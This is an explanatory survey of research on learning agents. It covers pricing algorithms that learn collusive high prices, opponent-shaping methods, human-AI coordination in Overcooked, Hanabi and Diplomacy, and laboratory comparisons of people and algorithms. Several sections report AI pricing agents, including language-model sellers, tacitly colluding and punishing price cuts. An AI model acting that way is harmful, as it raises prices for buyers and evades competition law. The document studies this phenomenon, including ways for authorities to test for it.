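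A single Q-learner in a stable environment will eventually find the best strategy if it explores enough. Two Q-learners facing each other may not, because the other's strategy is still changing while each one learns, so researchers run simulations to see what happens.

### Prices rise, and price cuts meet a response

The best-known simulations are by Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*. In their main market, two sellers offer similar but not identical products, so the cheaper seller gets more buyers but not all of them. Each unit costs 1 to produce. If the prices are p₁ and p₂, the first seller's share of the buyers is

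e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) / [e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1],

where the 1 at the end accounts for people who buy nothing. In the one-shot Nash equilibrium, both sellers charge about 1.47. Their joint profit is highest at about 1.92. By the formula, 6% of potential buyers go without at the lower price and 27% at the higher one.

The algorithms choose from 15 prices between 1.43 and 1.97 and remember one round. This gives 225 states and 3,375 cells. Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each setting and ended a session once neither algorithm's preferred price in any state had changed for 100,000 rounds. They measured the result by the profit gain:

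Δ = (average profit − Nash profit) / (monopoly profit − Nash profit).

A gain of 0% means competition and 100% means perfect collusion. Across 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration speed, the average gain was between 70% and 90%. In the setting that Calvano and colleagues examined most closely, it was 85%. It fell to 64% with three sellers and 56% with four, although adding sellers also made the tables larger and learning harder.

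Calvano and colleagues use a strict definition of collusion that high prices alone don't meet, so they changed the conditions to stop punishment from working. When they lowered δ to 0.35, making future profits matter little, the gain fell to 16%. The gain was also small when the algorithms had no memory and so could not respond to a price cut. The price grid alone can produce a gain of about 12%, because it does not include the exact Nash price.

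Calvano and colleagues also stopped the learning, forced one algorithm to cut its price for a single round, and then let both follow their learned strategies. When both had been charging 1.78, the most common shared price, the rival cut its price to about 1.54, regardless of the size of the forced cut. Prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven rounds. The forced cut reduced the deviating seller's discounted profit by 3% to 4% on average, and in the main test cutting the price was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases. After a small forced cut, both algorithms lowered their prices further before raising them again. Calvano and colleagues argue that prices would not overshoot like this if the system were simply returning to its resting point.

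The algorithms never learned grim trigger. Calvano and colleagues attribute this to exploration, because sooner or later one of the algorithms would undercut at random, and under grim trigger prices would then stay low. People who set prices themselves also make mistakes, but they don't start by choosing prices at random.

### When sellers take turns

Real sellers rarely change their prices at the same time. In *Autonomous Algorithmic Collusion*, Klein (2018) had two Q-learners take turns setting prices. Each price stood for two rounds, and each algorithm reacted only to its rival's current price. The cheaper seller served the whole market. With seven possible prices, each algorithm's Q-table had only 49 cells.

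Klein ran the simulation 1,000 times, for 500,000 rounds each. In 667 runs, the algorithms reached what Klein calls a collusive equilibrium, in which profits were above the competitive benchmark and neither algorithm could have earned more against its rival with any other strategy. In 241 of these runs, they charged exactly the price that maximised joint profit. When Klein forced one algorithm to cut its price in those 241 runs, prices spiralled down for a few rounds and then jumped back, and the algorithm that had cut its price lost more than it had gained from the cut.

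With 25 possible prices, the algorithms almost never reached an equilibrium. Instead, they undercut each other in small steps until one jumped back to a high price and the cycle restarted. The same seller always bore the cost of jumping, while the other benefited from the higher prices. Average profits stayed above the competitive benchmark, but the seller that made the jumps could have earned more with a different strategy.

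### Collusion or a failure to learn

Two sellers may keep prices high because each would lose by undercutting, or because neither has learned that undercutting pays. Calvano and colleagues acknowledge that earlier simulations by Waltman and Kaymak look like the second case, since output stayed low even when the algorithms had no memory and could not punish. According to *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, 2026), Abada and Lambin, who simulated Q-learners in a market modelled on energy trading, trace high prices to insufficient exploration. Asker and colleagues found that prices fell to the competitive level when short-sighted algorithms updated their estimates for every price they could have charged, not only the one they did charge.

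Lopes de Moraes and De Losso rebuilt Calvano and colleagues' market, trained 1,024 pairs of algorithms, and examined the finished strategies with learning switched off. They confirmed the original study's main observations. Prices settled about two-thirds of the way from the Nash price to the monopoly price. When one algorithm was forced to cut its price, its rival almost always lowered its own, and in 98% of pairs prices returned to where they had been. A one-round cut was unprofitable in 92% of pairs.

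Other tests fitted the idea of punishment less well:

- When they forced one algorithm to raise its price to the monopoly level, the rival responded with a price cut in 960 of the 1,024 pairs, much as it did to an undercut. Epivent and Lambin had found the same.
- In 914 pairs, prices returned to the same resting point from every one of the 225 states, so they would recover after any disturbance.
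- Matched with a grim-trigger player that started out cooperating, 77% of the algorithms undercut it within four rounds and never regained its cooperation.
- The most profitable long-run strategy against the partner's fixed behaviour would have earned an algorithm 17.5% more on average than what it was doing.

The responses to price rises and the return from every starting point don't rule out collusion. Two sellers who play win-stay lose-shift in the prisoner's dilemma also react to any mismatch and return to cooperation from any starting point, yet neither can gain by deviating if the punishment is harsh enough and they are patient enough. The grim-trigger test uses an unfamiliar partner, so it may show only that the strategies don't transfer to new partners.

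The 17.5% gain is harder to dismiss. Calvano and colleagues had concluded that even a very clever opponent could do little to exploit trained algorithms, and that about half their sessions ended in a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its strategy. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found only one such pair in 1,024. They attribute the difference mainly to the test. As they read the earlier paper, it checked whether an algorithm could gain by changing one move and then returning to its usual strategy. They checked every possible plan, including repeated undercutting that the rival's table doesn't lead it to punish. Training also matters somewhat. In five pairs that they trained until the strategies were stable, as in the original study, the average gain was 10.4%.

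Lopes de Moraes and De Losso needed the rival's complete table to find the best strategy, and a real competitor would not have that table. High prices could therefore last a long time even though a better strategy exists. But a seller who found that strategy would have good reason to use it, whereas a true cartel would have removed that reason.

Klein's results suggest that the size of the problem matters. His test also allowed for every possible plan, and two-thirds of the runs passed with seven prices. With 25 prices almost none did, although profits stayed high. Q-learners can thus learn strategies that make undercutting unprofitable, at least in a very small game. In larger games, prices stay high even though the strategies are rarely in equilibrium. This may not be "collusion" in the economists' strict sense, but buyers pay more whether or not it is.

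### Years of learning

Calvano and colleagues' algorithms needed 850,000 rounds on average to settle at the midpoint of the study's settings. Hettich (2021), in *Algorithmic Collusion*, calculated that this would take more than three years even with 30 price changes an hour. The seller would also charge mostly random prices early on, which can be expensive. Calvano and colleagues reply that profits begin to rise long before learning ends, and that firms can train their algorithms in a simulation first.

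Faster algorithms are another answer. Q-learning updates its table one cell at a time and learns nothing about a price of 1.70 from what happened at 1.74. Hettich replaced the table with a neural network, which applies what it learns in one state to similar states. Two of these algorithms began to raise prices after about 20,000 rounds, or four weeks at the same rate. Collusion weakened as Hettich added sellers and had disappeared once there were seven. It seemed possible again in large markets when he changed how the algorithms represented the market's state.

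Learning is even slower in more realistic markets. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso gave the algorithms 2 million rounds and refined the price grid from 15 prices to 200, prices ended up 23% of the way from the Nash price to the monopoly price instead of 64%. Calvano and colleagues let one seller enter and leave the market at random, which lowered the average profit gain to below 60% and made undercutting profitable in a sizeable share of cases. Dorner (2021) argues in *Algorithmic collusion* that simple algorithms in simple simulated markets avoid many of the problems that occur when machine learning is used in practice, and that these problems could be particularly damaging to collusion.

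### Similar algorithms and correlated exploration

In most simulations, both sellers run the same program, and this could produce high prices by accident. Klein describes work by Hansen, Misra and Pai in which two sellers use an algorithm that tries whichever price has the greatest potential. If demand is not too noisy, the algorithms come to test high prices together and low prices together, so neither learns what happens when it charges less than its rival. Huck and colleagues simulated a rule that repeats a change after a success and reverses it after a failure, which raises prices in a similar way. Izquierdo and Izquierdo found that this effect breaks down after minor changes to the payoffs.

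The Q-learners are less exposed to this problem because they see each other's prices and explore randomly and independently. Klein's algorithms also take turns setting prices. Most of the profit gain remains when the two sellers have different costs. When Calvano and colleagues cut one seller's unit cost from 1 to 0.25, the gain fell only from 85% to 71%.

Both sellers still used Q-learning, however, and Calvano and colleagues called for tests with different kinds of algorithm. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) reports a test that paired a Q-learner, already trained with another Q-learner, with a seller run by a language model. This pair did not reach sustained collusion in runs of 1,000 rounds, although two copies of the language model had reached it after 195 rounds on average. Since 1,000 rounds is very little time for a Q-learner to adapt, the experiment is better evidence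 about the first weeks of such a market than about its long-run outcome.

### What happens with an unfamiliar partner

If firms train their algorithms in advance, each algorithm will face a rival in the market that it has never played. Calvano and colleagues simulated this by splitting up their trained pairs and forming new ones. The profit gain dropped from 85% to about 20%. The algorithms then kept learning without exploring, and the profit gain recovered most of the loss in less than a tenth of the original training time. That is still tens of thousands of rounds, during which the sellers earn less.

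Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2022), in *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, ran the same kind of test with learning turned off. Their algorithms had trained in identical markets, in separate runs that differed only in their random numbers. Within the original pairs, the profit gain was between 70% and 87%. When they paired algorithms from different runs, the gain fell to the Nash level on average and did not recover with further play. In a second test, the new rival also had different production costs, and the gain fell by 72% on average. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso formed 2,000 new pairs, prices also fell, from 67% to 13% of the way to the monopoly level.

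This happens because a table contains much more than the price the pair settled on. Two pairs may both end up charging 1.78 but respond quite differently to a rival charging 1.62, because chance determined which responses each pair tried early on. An algorithm from one pair then treats its new partner's ordinary price as a deviation and cuts its own price, the partner responds in its own way, and their prices never recover. Each original pair had a convention that doesn't work with other partners. Human-like agents may have an advantage here, since strangers who learned from the same culture already share some conventions.

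Eschenbaum and colleagues found that high prices can persist when algorithms are paired with new rivals, if each algorithm sees only its own last price. In markets where this restriction produced high prices in training, new pairs did just as well as the original ones. This follows almost automatically, because an algorithm that can't see its rival charges the same prices whoever the rival is. But it also can't respond to a price cut, so an opponent that kept learning could undercut it and take its customers. The result matters mainly because competitors could agree on how to design their algorithms, or gradually adopt a common industry practice, without ever discussing prices. Eschenbaum and colleagues think authorities should watch for this.

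### Learning that takes the partner's learning into account

A Q-learner treats its rival as part of the environment, so it does not account for the rival's learning or for its own effect on what the rival learns. In *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2017), Foerster and colleagues introduced a method, LOLA, that accounts for both. They describe it as the first method in its field that aims to shape how other agents learn.

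A naive learner adjusts its strategy in the direction that would raise its payoff if its partner stayed the same. According to *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022), a LOLA agent predicts how one naive learning step will change its partner, then adjusts its own strategy to do well against the changed partner. The calculation accounts for how the LOLA agent's own strategy affects the size and direction of the partner's step.

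Suppose that a single number, θ, describes each agent's strategy, and that V₁ and V₂ are their payoffs. The rule, which *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (2021) gives in its general form, is then

change in θ₁ ∝ ∂V₁/∂θ₁ + η × (∂V₁/∂θ₂) × (∂²V₂/∂θ₁∂θ₂).

A naive learner uses only the first term. The second term is the product of the partner's learning rate η, how much the first agent gains when its partner's strategy changes, and how much the first agent's strategy alters the direction in which the partner learns.

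The earlier pricing version of the prisoner's dilemma, in which each agent earns 120 if both cooperate and 90 if both defect, and a lone defector earns 180, shows why this leads to reciprocity. The partner currently cooperates in half the rounds, at random. The first agent defects whenever the partner has just defected, and when the partner has just cooperated, it cooperates with a probability that it can adjust. The partner is a naive learner that changes its rate of cooperation by 0.01 times the slope of its average payoff.

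| Chance of returning a favour | Average payoff if the partner stays the same | Partner's cooperation after one learning step | First agent's payoff after that step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 116 | 20% | 100 |
| 60% | 113 | 32% | 103 |
| 100% (tit-for-tat) | 98 | 80% | 109 |

A naive learner updates using the second column, where returning favours lowers its payoff, so it returns them less often. Its partner then has less reason to cooperate, and both end up defecting. A LOLA agent uses the last column and moves towards tit-for-tat, only to raise its own payoff and not because it prefers fairness. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, two LOLA agents learn to play tit-for-tat with high probability, and Foerster and colleagues say that taking the partner's learning step into account is crucial for this. In a market, the same reasoning would favour high prices.

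However, *COLA* (2022) points out a logical flaw in LOLA. Each agent assumes its partner is a naive learner, which is false when both use LOLA. Each therefore tries to shape the other without accounting for the other's attempts to shape it, which the paper calls "arrogant" behaviour. As a result, LOLA agents can move away from an outcome that should have been stable.

*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) applies the idea to agents built on language models. In one experiment, two naive learners in a repeated prisoner's dilemma ended up defecting and earned 1 each. The researchers then replaced one of them with a "shaper", trained to influence how its partner learned, and changed the shaper's payoffs so that mutual cooperation was its best outcome. With those payoffs, the equilibrium was for the shaper to cooperate and its partner to exploit it. But in every run both cooperated, and the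 partner, whose payoffs were unchanged, earned 2.86. The shaper had therefore taught its partner to cooperate. The experiment doesn't show that a selfish shaper would do the same, because this one's payoffs favored mutual cooperation.

### From simulated markets to real ones

These simulations can show that a mechanism is possible. Klein's runs prove that two programs can learn a self-enforcing high price without communicating or being told to collude, which some people had doubted. The simulations can't show how often this happens, because that depends on which programs firms use, how they train them and which other programs those compete against. Firms seldom disclose any of this. Klein thinks it unlikely that anyone sets prices with pure Q-learning, and Calvano and colleagues present their own work as a proof of concept.

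Simulation may be more informative about a particular case. Calvano and colleagues suggest that an authority that suspects collusion could demand the firms' pricing programs and test them in a copy of their market, which is impossible with human managers. The later findings imply that forcing a one-round price cut would not be a sufficient test, because many pairs would look like a cartel even though one of the sellers had a better plan of undercutting available. The authority would also need to search for the most profitable response to each program and try the programs with unfamiliar partners.

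## Agents trained on records of human play

When Calvano and colleagues gave their trained pricing algorithms new partners, most of the extra profit disappeared. Agents that learn to cooperate through self-play have the same problem with people, because they settle on conventions that a stranger can't know. Training on records of human play can reduce the problem, but an agent that simply copies people often plays worse than they do. In one kitchen game, an agent trained without human data worked better with people than one trained on a small amount of it.

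### Why self-play fails in cooperative games

Self-play has produced programs that beat the best human players at chess, Go and poker, where one side's gain is the other's loss. A human mistake can only help the program in these games. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, use two tiny games to show why a mistake can hurt the agent when the players are cooperating. In the competitive game, the agent chooses a branch where it would get 3 points against a perfect opponent, and it gets 7 when the opponent errs. In the cooperative game, both players receive the same reward. The agent chooses a branch worth 8 points with a perfect partner, but when the partner errs, both get 1, the worst result in the game.

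Even a partner who makes no mistakes may follow a different convention. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, give the example of two strangers who each choose one of ten levers without communicating. They earn 1 point if they both choose the same one of the first nine levers, 0.9 if they both choose the tenth, and nothing if they choose different levers. Two agents that train together, known as self-play, will settle on one of the first nine, but which one is an accident of training. If agents from separate training runs then meet, they match about one time in nine and earn 0.11 on average. They would earn 0.9 every time if both chose the tenth lever, but self-play never leads them to it because matching on any other lever earns more.

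Hu and colleagues found the same failure in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see their partner's cards but not their own. Players share a limited supply of hints about colour or number, and score up to 25 points by playing cards in the right order. Bots trained through self-play scored 24 with copies of themselves and 2.5 with bots from other training runs. In one mismatched pair, a bot hinted a certain colour to mean "discard your first card", but its partner took the hint to mean "play your second card".

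### A cloned partner in the kitchen

Carroll and colleagues built a simplified version of the video game Overcooked to test whether human data would help. Two cooks share a kitchen, where they put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it on a dish and serve it. Both earn 20 points for each soup. The game has five kitchens, which pose different problems. In one, the cooks walk around a ring and block each other unless they go the same way. In another, a counter separates them and neither can make soup alone.

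Carroll and colleagues recorded pairs of people playing online and discarded incomplete games and those with very low scores. This left 12 to 17 games per kitchen, each about 1,200 time steps long. A small neural network then learned to predict a player's next move from 64 features of the situation, such as the distance to the nearest onion and the position of the other cook. The clones sometimes got stuck, such as by repeatedly walking into each other, so the researchers made them take a random action after three steps in the same place.

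For each kitchen, Carroll and colleagues trained one clone on half of the games and another on the rest. A new agent trained with the first clone, learning by trial and error to earn as many points as possible. The second clone stood in for a human in tests. In most kitchens, an agent that trained with the clone from the start never learned to cook well, because it could leave the work to the clone. The researchers therefore started the agent's training with self-play and gradually brought in the clone.

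When paired with the stand-in, self-play agents barely matched a plain clone, though they did extremely well with their own copies. The agent that had trained with a clone did much better. Carroll and colleagues also recruited 60 people, each of whom played all five kitchens with one type of agent. In three kitchens, the clone-trained agent beat both the self-play agent and an agent from a small population that had trained together. In the other two, it roughly matched the better of them. Its overall advantage was statistically significant.

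The evidence is weaker than this suggests, because Carroll and colleagues left out 41 games. In some, the recording was faulty or the person did nothing. In many, the person got in the agent's way instead of cooking, perhaps to see how it would react. With those games included, the clone-trained agent still beat the population-trained one, but its lead over the self-play agent narrowly missed significance (p = 0.06).

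The human participants also made the self-play agents look better by adapting to them. In the smallest kitchen, these agents always carried soup along the same route, even when somebody was standing there, and people learned to keep out of the way, which a clone can't learn to do during a game. In a kitchen with two pots, however, the self-play agents used only one and waited beside it while the person filled the other, whereas the clone-trained agent used both.

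Training with a clone may have helped because the clone taught the agent what people do, or simply because the clone was more erratic than a copy of the agent and so prepared the agent for a wider range of situations. Carroll and colleagues thought the second explanation unlikely, partly because population training had not solved the problem, but later experiments gave it more support.

### Doing without human data

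Hu and colleagues' method, other-play, trains an agent with a partner that sees the same game under different labels. In Hanabi, the program shuffles the colours separately for each player, so one player's red may be the other's blue. A convention such as "blue means discard" then stops working, so the agents have to find strategies that don't depend on specific colours. In the lever game, shuffling the labels leads the agents to choose the odd lever, the only one they can identify without labels.

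In Hanabi, the researchers also tested an extra training task, in which the bot predicted whether each of its cards was playable. This helped too, and combining the two methods worked best.

| Training method | Score with itself | Score with other runs |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 24.0 | 2.5 |
| Self-play with other-play | 23.9 | 15.3 |
| Self-play with the extra task | 24.1 | 17.7 |
| Self-play with both | 24.1 | 22.1 |

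Twenty members of a board game club, who knew Hanabi but were not experts, then each played one game with the best other-play bot and one with a leading self-play bot. They averaged 15.75 points with the other-play bot and 9.15 with the self-play bot. Both bots played the same 20 decks, though with different people on each deck, and the other-play bot scored higher on 15 and tied on two. The self-play bot had scored 21 with separately trained versions of itself, so a bot that does well with other bots may still do poorly with people. An earlier bot, with rules written by hand for playing with people, had averaged about 15 with a different group of people. The comparison is rough because the groups differed, but other-play seems to have done about as well without any knowledge of how people play.

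Other-play requires the programmer to say which labels are interchangeable, and private conventions can survive in anything that isn't shuffled. One bot, for example, used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card". Agents trained this way also learn to ignore labels, so they can't use the clues that people find in them. Two friends who lose each other in New York may both head for the same famous place because its name means something to them.

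In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) used a different method, fictitious co-play, in the Overcooked kitchens. They trained 32 agents by self-play, each from a different random starting point, and saved three versions of each: untrained, half-trained and fully trained. A new agent then learned to work with all 96. The 32 agents had developed different conventions, and their early versions served as beginners. Because these partners no longer learned, the new agent had to adapt to them.

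In the test with people, 114 participants played 20 one-minute games each, with agents from every training method. Teams with the fictitious co-play agent delivered significantly more soups than teams with a self-play agent, a population-trained agent or an agent trained with a cloned human. Participants also preferred the fictitious co-play agent as a partner, though only narrowly over the clone-trained agent (p = 0.047). The clone-trained agent again beat the self-play agent but was not significantly better than the population-trained agent.

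When Strouse and colleagues left unskilled partners out of an agent's training and used only fully trained ones, its deliveries per game fell from 10.6 to 4.7 alongside an agent cloned from human play, and from 8.6 to 1.0 alongside an untrained agent. Training with varied partners also made the agent's habits more like those of humans. People used the two pots about equally, and so did the fictitious co-play agent, while all the other agents, including the one trained with a human clone, strongly preferred one pot.

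Much of the cloned partner's benefit may therefore have come from its mistakes and variety. But the comparison was uneven, because the fictitious co-play agent had 96 partners while the other agent had one clone, built from half of only five recorded games per kitchen. Strouse and colleagues suggest combining variety with human-like play, and cite work by Knott and colleagues in which training with several clones made agents more robust with unfamiliar partners.

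*Inner Speech as Behavior Guides* (2026) aims to imitate a range of human styles that a developer can steer with short descriptions, such as a sentence about fetching onions quickly but less precisely. The clones from 2019 are also still used as test partners. *BCR-DRL* (2024) evaluates a new training method with them in three of the original kitchens, where most clones had played about as well as an average person. But even a good clone doesn't adapt during a game, and in the original study, agents differed more when paired with clones than with people, so high scores with these clones still need checking with human partners.

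### Predicting people and playing like them

Cloning needs far more data in complex games, and chess has plenty. The Maia chess models learned to predict human moves from about 10 million online games per rating band. Jacob, Wu and colleagues report in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021) that the strongest version correctly predicted 53.2% of moves by players in its band. But it seemed to play worse than those players, except in very fast games.

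Jacob and colleagues' explanation is that strong players plan, whereas a clone predicts a move without looking ahead. They therefore combined Maia with a search program that looks ahead but favours moves the clone considers likely. This raised accuracy in predicting human moves from 53.2% to 54.3%, and the same method raised it from 57.8% to 58.5% in Go. Playing strength improved much more. With suitable settings, the versions with search won more than 85% of their games against the plain clones and still predicted human moves better.

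Accuracy on single moves is an incomplete test of whether a model plays like people. Two models can differ by a percentage point in accuracy and be far apart in skill. Small errors can also add up, because a clone that makes one odd move may reach a position that is missing from its training records, where its next prediction is likely to be worse. A model that researchers want to use in place of human participants may therefore predict what people do next in a recorded game but drift away from human behaviour when it plays a whole game by itself.

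### Search that stays close to human play

Jacob and colleagues then extended the idea to games where players move at the same time. Their method, piKL, is a form of human-regularised search: it looks for valuable actions but charges a price for departing from what people would do. Let τ(a) be the probability that a cloned human would choose action a, Q(a) the action's estimated value, and π(a) the probability that the agent will choose it. The agent picks its probabilities to maximise

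Σ π(a) Q(a) − λ Σ π(a) ln[π(a)/τ(a)].

The sum on the left is the expected value. The sum after λ measures how far the agent departs from the clone, and is zero if their probabilities are the same. The number λ sets the price of departing. Solving for the best probabilities gives a simple rule:

π(a) ∝ τ(a) × e^(Q(a)/λ).

Suppose an agent has two possible moves. The clone chooses the usual move 90% of the time and the unusual one 10%, but the unusual move is worth 0.4 and the usual one only 0.3. If λ is 0.1, the weights are 0.9 × e³ ≈ 18.1 for the usual move and 0.1 × e⁴ ≈ 5.5 for the unusual one, so the agent chooses the unusual move 23% of the time.

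| λ | Usual move | Unusual move |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89% | 11% |
| 0.1 | 77% | 23% |
| 0.01 | 0.04% | 99.96% |

With a large λ the agent is almost a clone, and with a small one it nearly always takes the more valuable move. The two moves are equally likely when λ is about 0.046.

If both moves are worth the same, the exponential terms cancel and the agent chooses them 90% and 10% of the time, whatever λ is. A pure value-maximiser would have no reason to prefer either. Even a weak pull towards human play can therefore determine which of several equally good conventions the agent follows, a choice that self-play gets wrong.

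In a game with several players, an action's value depends on what the others do. The program therefore gets a list of each player's likely actions from the clone and simulates the turn many times. Each time, every player draws an action using the rule, and the program updates its estimate of how well each action does against the others' choices. Jacob and colleagues proved that a player who follows this procedure has almost no regret if its payoff includes the penalty for departing from human play.

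They tested it in Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players compete for control of Europe. Players write down their orders and reveal them at the same time, and an army can support another player's attack or defence. Only one player can win outright, but hardly anyone does well without help from other players. In the "no-press" version, players can't talk and can signal their intentions only through their moves.

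With λ at 0.1, piKL predicted human orders about as well as the clone did and scored 1.4 times as much when playing against six clones. With λ at 0.001, it scored slightly higher and predicted human orders better than the same kind of search without the penalty for departing from human play.

### Diplomacy against people

Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, used the method during training as well as play. Their agent, Diplodocus, learned by playing itself while the penalty kept it near a human clone. It also treated λ as uncertain, to allow for some players who stick closely to usual human play and others who follow value more. It chose its own orders with a low λ, so its moves followed value more closely. Much of its human-likeness therefore lay in its predictions of other players' moves.

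The researchers entered four agents in a tournament of 200 games with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Each game had six people and one agent, so an equal share of the points would be about 14%. The people knew that one player was an agent but not which one.

| Agent | Training | Average score (± standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Self-play, kept close to human play | 27% ± 4% |
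| Diplodocus-Low | The same, with a weaker pull for some simulated players | 26% ± 4% |
| BRBot | Best reply to human clones | 23% ± 4% |
| DORA | Self-play without human data | 13% ± 3% |

Diplodocus-High also ranked first on a rating that adjusts for the opponents and the starting country, just ahead of a person who averaged 25% over 13 games. Three expert players reviewed the games without knowing which agent was which, and all three picked a version of Diplodocus as both the strongest agent and the one they would most like to cooperate with.

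Human data clearly helped here. DORA had reached superhuman strength in a two-player version of Diplomacy, where cooperation doesn't matter, but scored less than an equal share when playing with people. It trailed Diplodocus-High by 14 points, nearly three standard errors. BRBot, the Diplomacy counterpart of the clone-trained cook, also scored well above DORA.

The 4-point gap between Diplodocus and BRBot in the tournament is less than one standard error, so it doesn't settle whether Diplodocus was better. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that the tournament doesn't prove Diplodocus is better than the best human players. Games among a mixed group of agents give clearer evidence. In those, the two versions of Diplodocus scored 29% and 28%, and BRBot scored 18%. Bakhtin and colleagues think BRBot had learned to exploit blunders that clones make more often than people do.

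Those games also showed that starting from human data isn't enough. An agent that started as a human clone and then trained through ordinary self-play scored 15%, compared with 13% for one that started from scratch. Without a continuing penalty, the agent drifted away from human conventions during self-play.

Cicero, which Meta presented in November 2022, extended this work to the full game, in which players negotiate in words. According to *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022), it combines a language model with planning and reinforcement learning. It infers other players' beliefs and intentions from their conversations, plans its moves, and writes messages to support those moves. Over 40 games in an anonymous online league, it scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game. *Human level full press Diplomacy: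 some bare facts*, a forum post from the day of the announcement, puts the number of human players at 82.

Cicero's score is for the whole system, so it doesn't show how much of its success came from its messages and how much from its moves. Cicero and Diplodocus also both played anonymously, and people cooperate less with partners they know to be machines. Success in these games therefore shows that people could work with the agents' behaviour, but not how people would treat an ally they knew was a machine.

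Cicero needed a planner and a large archive of past games to play a single board game. Language-model agents now learn many human conventions from general text, including how to haggle over a price, but how closely they should follow those conventions is still an open question.

### When a little randomness works better

Copying people is most useful when they already have a convention that works, and may add nothing when they are still looking for one. In an experiment by Shirado and Christakis (2017), slightly random bots helped people coordinate. According to Tsvetkova and colleagues, the bots helped most when solutions were hard to find, and they also reduced conflicts between people who had no direct contact with a bot.

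A small example shows how this can happen. Four players stand in a row, and each must choose red or blue so that no neighbours match. They have chosen red, blue, blue, red. The two in the middle clash, but neither can gain by switching, since each would then clash with the player at the end instead. The players at the ends have no clash, so if everyone switches only when it helps them, the group is stuck.

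Now suppose the second player is a bot that switches to red at random. The row becomes red, red, blue, red. This ends the third player's clash without that player doing anything, but the first player, a person, now clashes with the bot. That person can switch to blue, which gives blue, red, blue, red and solves the problem.

The bots in the group-formation game were slow to adapt and had the opposite effect, holding the mixed groups back. All-bot groups did better than mixed ones, so the bots could evidently handle the game itself. They had trouble playing it with people, even though they had learned from people.

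The kitchen experiments fit this pattern, because an agent gained more from practice with varied partners than from a single copy of human play. In Diplomacy, however, randomness can do harm, because experienced players already share many expectations about who will support whom, and an agent that ignores those expectations loses allies. Randomness can also do harm in the row of four once the players have solved the problem, because a bot that switches colour again clashes with both of its neighbours.

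## Laboratory experiments with people and algorithms in the same game

In most of the simulations, pricing algorithms competed only with other algorithms, so the results don't tell us whether people would have colluded just as well, or what happens when a person joins the market. Laboratory experiments test both by putting people and trained algorithms into the same game. Two algorithms charge more than two people, but one algorithm and one person charge about as much as two people. In markets with three sellers, a single algorithm raised prices in one experiment and seems to have lowered them in another. When people could choose whether to use an algorithm, prices ended up lower than when nobody had one.

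### The human baseline

People usually cooperate more in repeated games than Q-learning algorithms do. *Algorithmic Cooperation* (Kasberger, Martin and colleagues, 2026) compared the two in twelve versions of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In every version, a player who defected against a cooperator got 50 points and the cooperator got 12. If both defected, each got 25. The reward for mutual cooperation, R, was 32, 40 or 48. The discount factor, which for people was the chance of another round, was 0.5, 0.75, 0.9 or 0.95.

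Kasberger and colleagues recruited 240 people for four of the versions and took the human results for the other eight from earlier experiments. People played several matches, and each match was a series of rounds with one partner. Kasberger and colleagues also trained 1,000 pairs of algorithms for each version, using settings from Calvano and colleagues, and measured cooperation after the learning had finished. The table shows the share of cooperative choices, first for people and then for algorithms.

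| Discount factor | R = 32 | R = 40 | R = 48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8% / 0% | 21% / 0% | 45% / 3% |
| 0.75 | 19% / 0% | 60% / 0% | 68% / 31% |
| 0.9 | 36% / 9% | 80% / 39% | 89% / 66% |
| 0.95 | 52% / 38% | 83% / 55% | 88% / 60% |

People cooperated more than the algorithms in all twelve versions of the game, and the difference was statistically significant in eight. In the other four, which all had a discount factor of 0.9 or 0.95, cooperation varied so much between pairs of algorithms that even a gap of 41 points was not significant.

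Both people and algorithms responded to incentives, but the algorithms gave up on cooperation much sooner. In theory, two players can sustain cooperation by threatening to defect for ever if

R / (1 − δ) ≥ 50 + 25δ / (1 − δ), which means δ ≥ (50 − R) / 25.

The threshold is 0.72 when R is 32, 0.4 when R is 40 and 0.08 when R is 48, so cooperation is ruled out only in the version in the top left corner of the table. But the algorithms cooperated less than 1% of the time in three other versions too. In one of these, with R at 40 and a discount factor of 0.75, people cooperated 60% of the time.

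The comparison also depends on how much the algorithms explore. In these runs, each algorithm visited each cell of its table about 20 times through random exploration alone. When Kasberger and colleagues raised this to 1,000, the algorithms cooperated slightly more than people in two versions, both with a discount factor of 0.95 (85% against 83% when R was 40, and 91% against 88% when it was 48). But when R was 32, the extra exploration cut their cooperation from 38% to 8%. With more exploration, the algorithms cooperated even more where cooperation paid well and even less elsewhere.

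The human figures include early matches, when people were still learning, but the algorithms' figures come from after they had finished learning. People also changed partners between matches, while each algorithm kept the same one. To test whether this mattered, the researchers trained algorithms in groups of ten that changed partners as the people had. The gap between people and algorithms widened, and these algorithms cooperated less than 10% of the time unless the discount factor was 0.95 and R was at least 40. Kasberger and colleagues point out that people have learned to cooperate throughout their lives and can infer each other's intentions, while algorithms start with no prior knowledge.

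### Different ways of cooperating

Tit-for-tat, grim trigger and their close variants made up 83% to 95% of human strategies in the four versions with a discount factor of at least 0.9 and R of at least 40. Algorithms that trained with a fixed partner sometimes learned tit-for-tat but hardly ever grim trigger. Many learned win-stay lose-shift or a strategy that Kasberger and colleagues call win-shift lose-shift, which they believe nobody had documented before.

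Win-shift lose-shift cooperates only if both players defected in the previous round. Two algorithms that play it alternate between cooperating together and defecting together, so when R is 48 they average 36.5 points a round instead of 48. Either could do better by always defecting, which would earn 50 instead of 48 in every other round.

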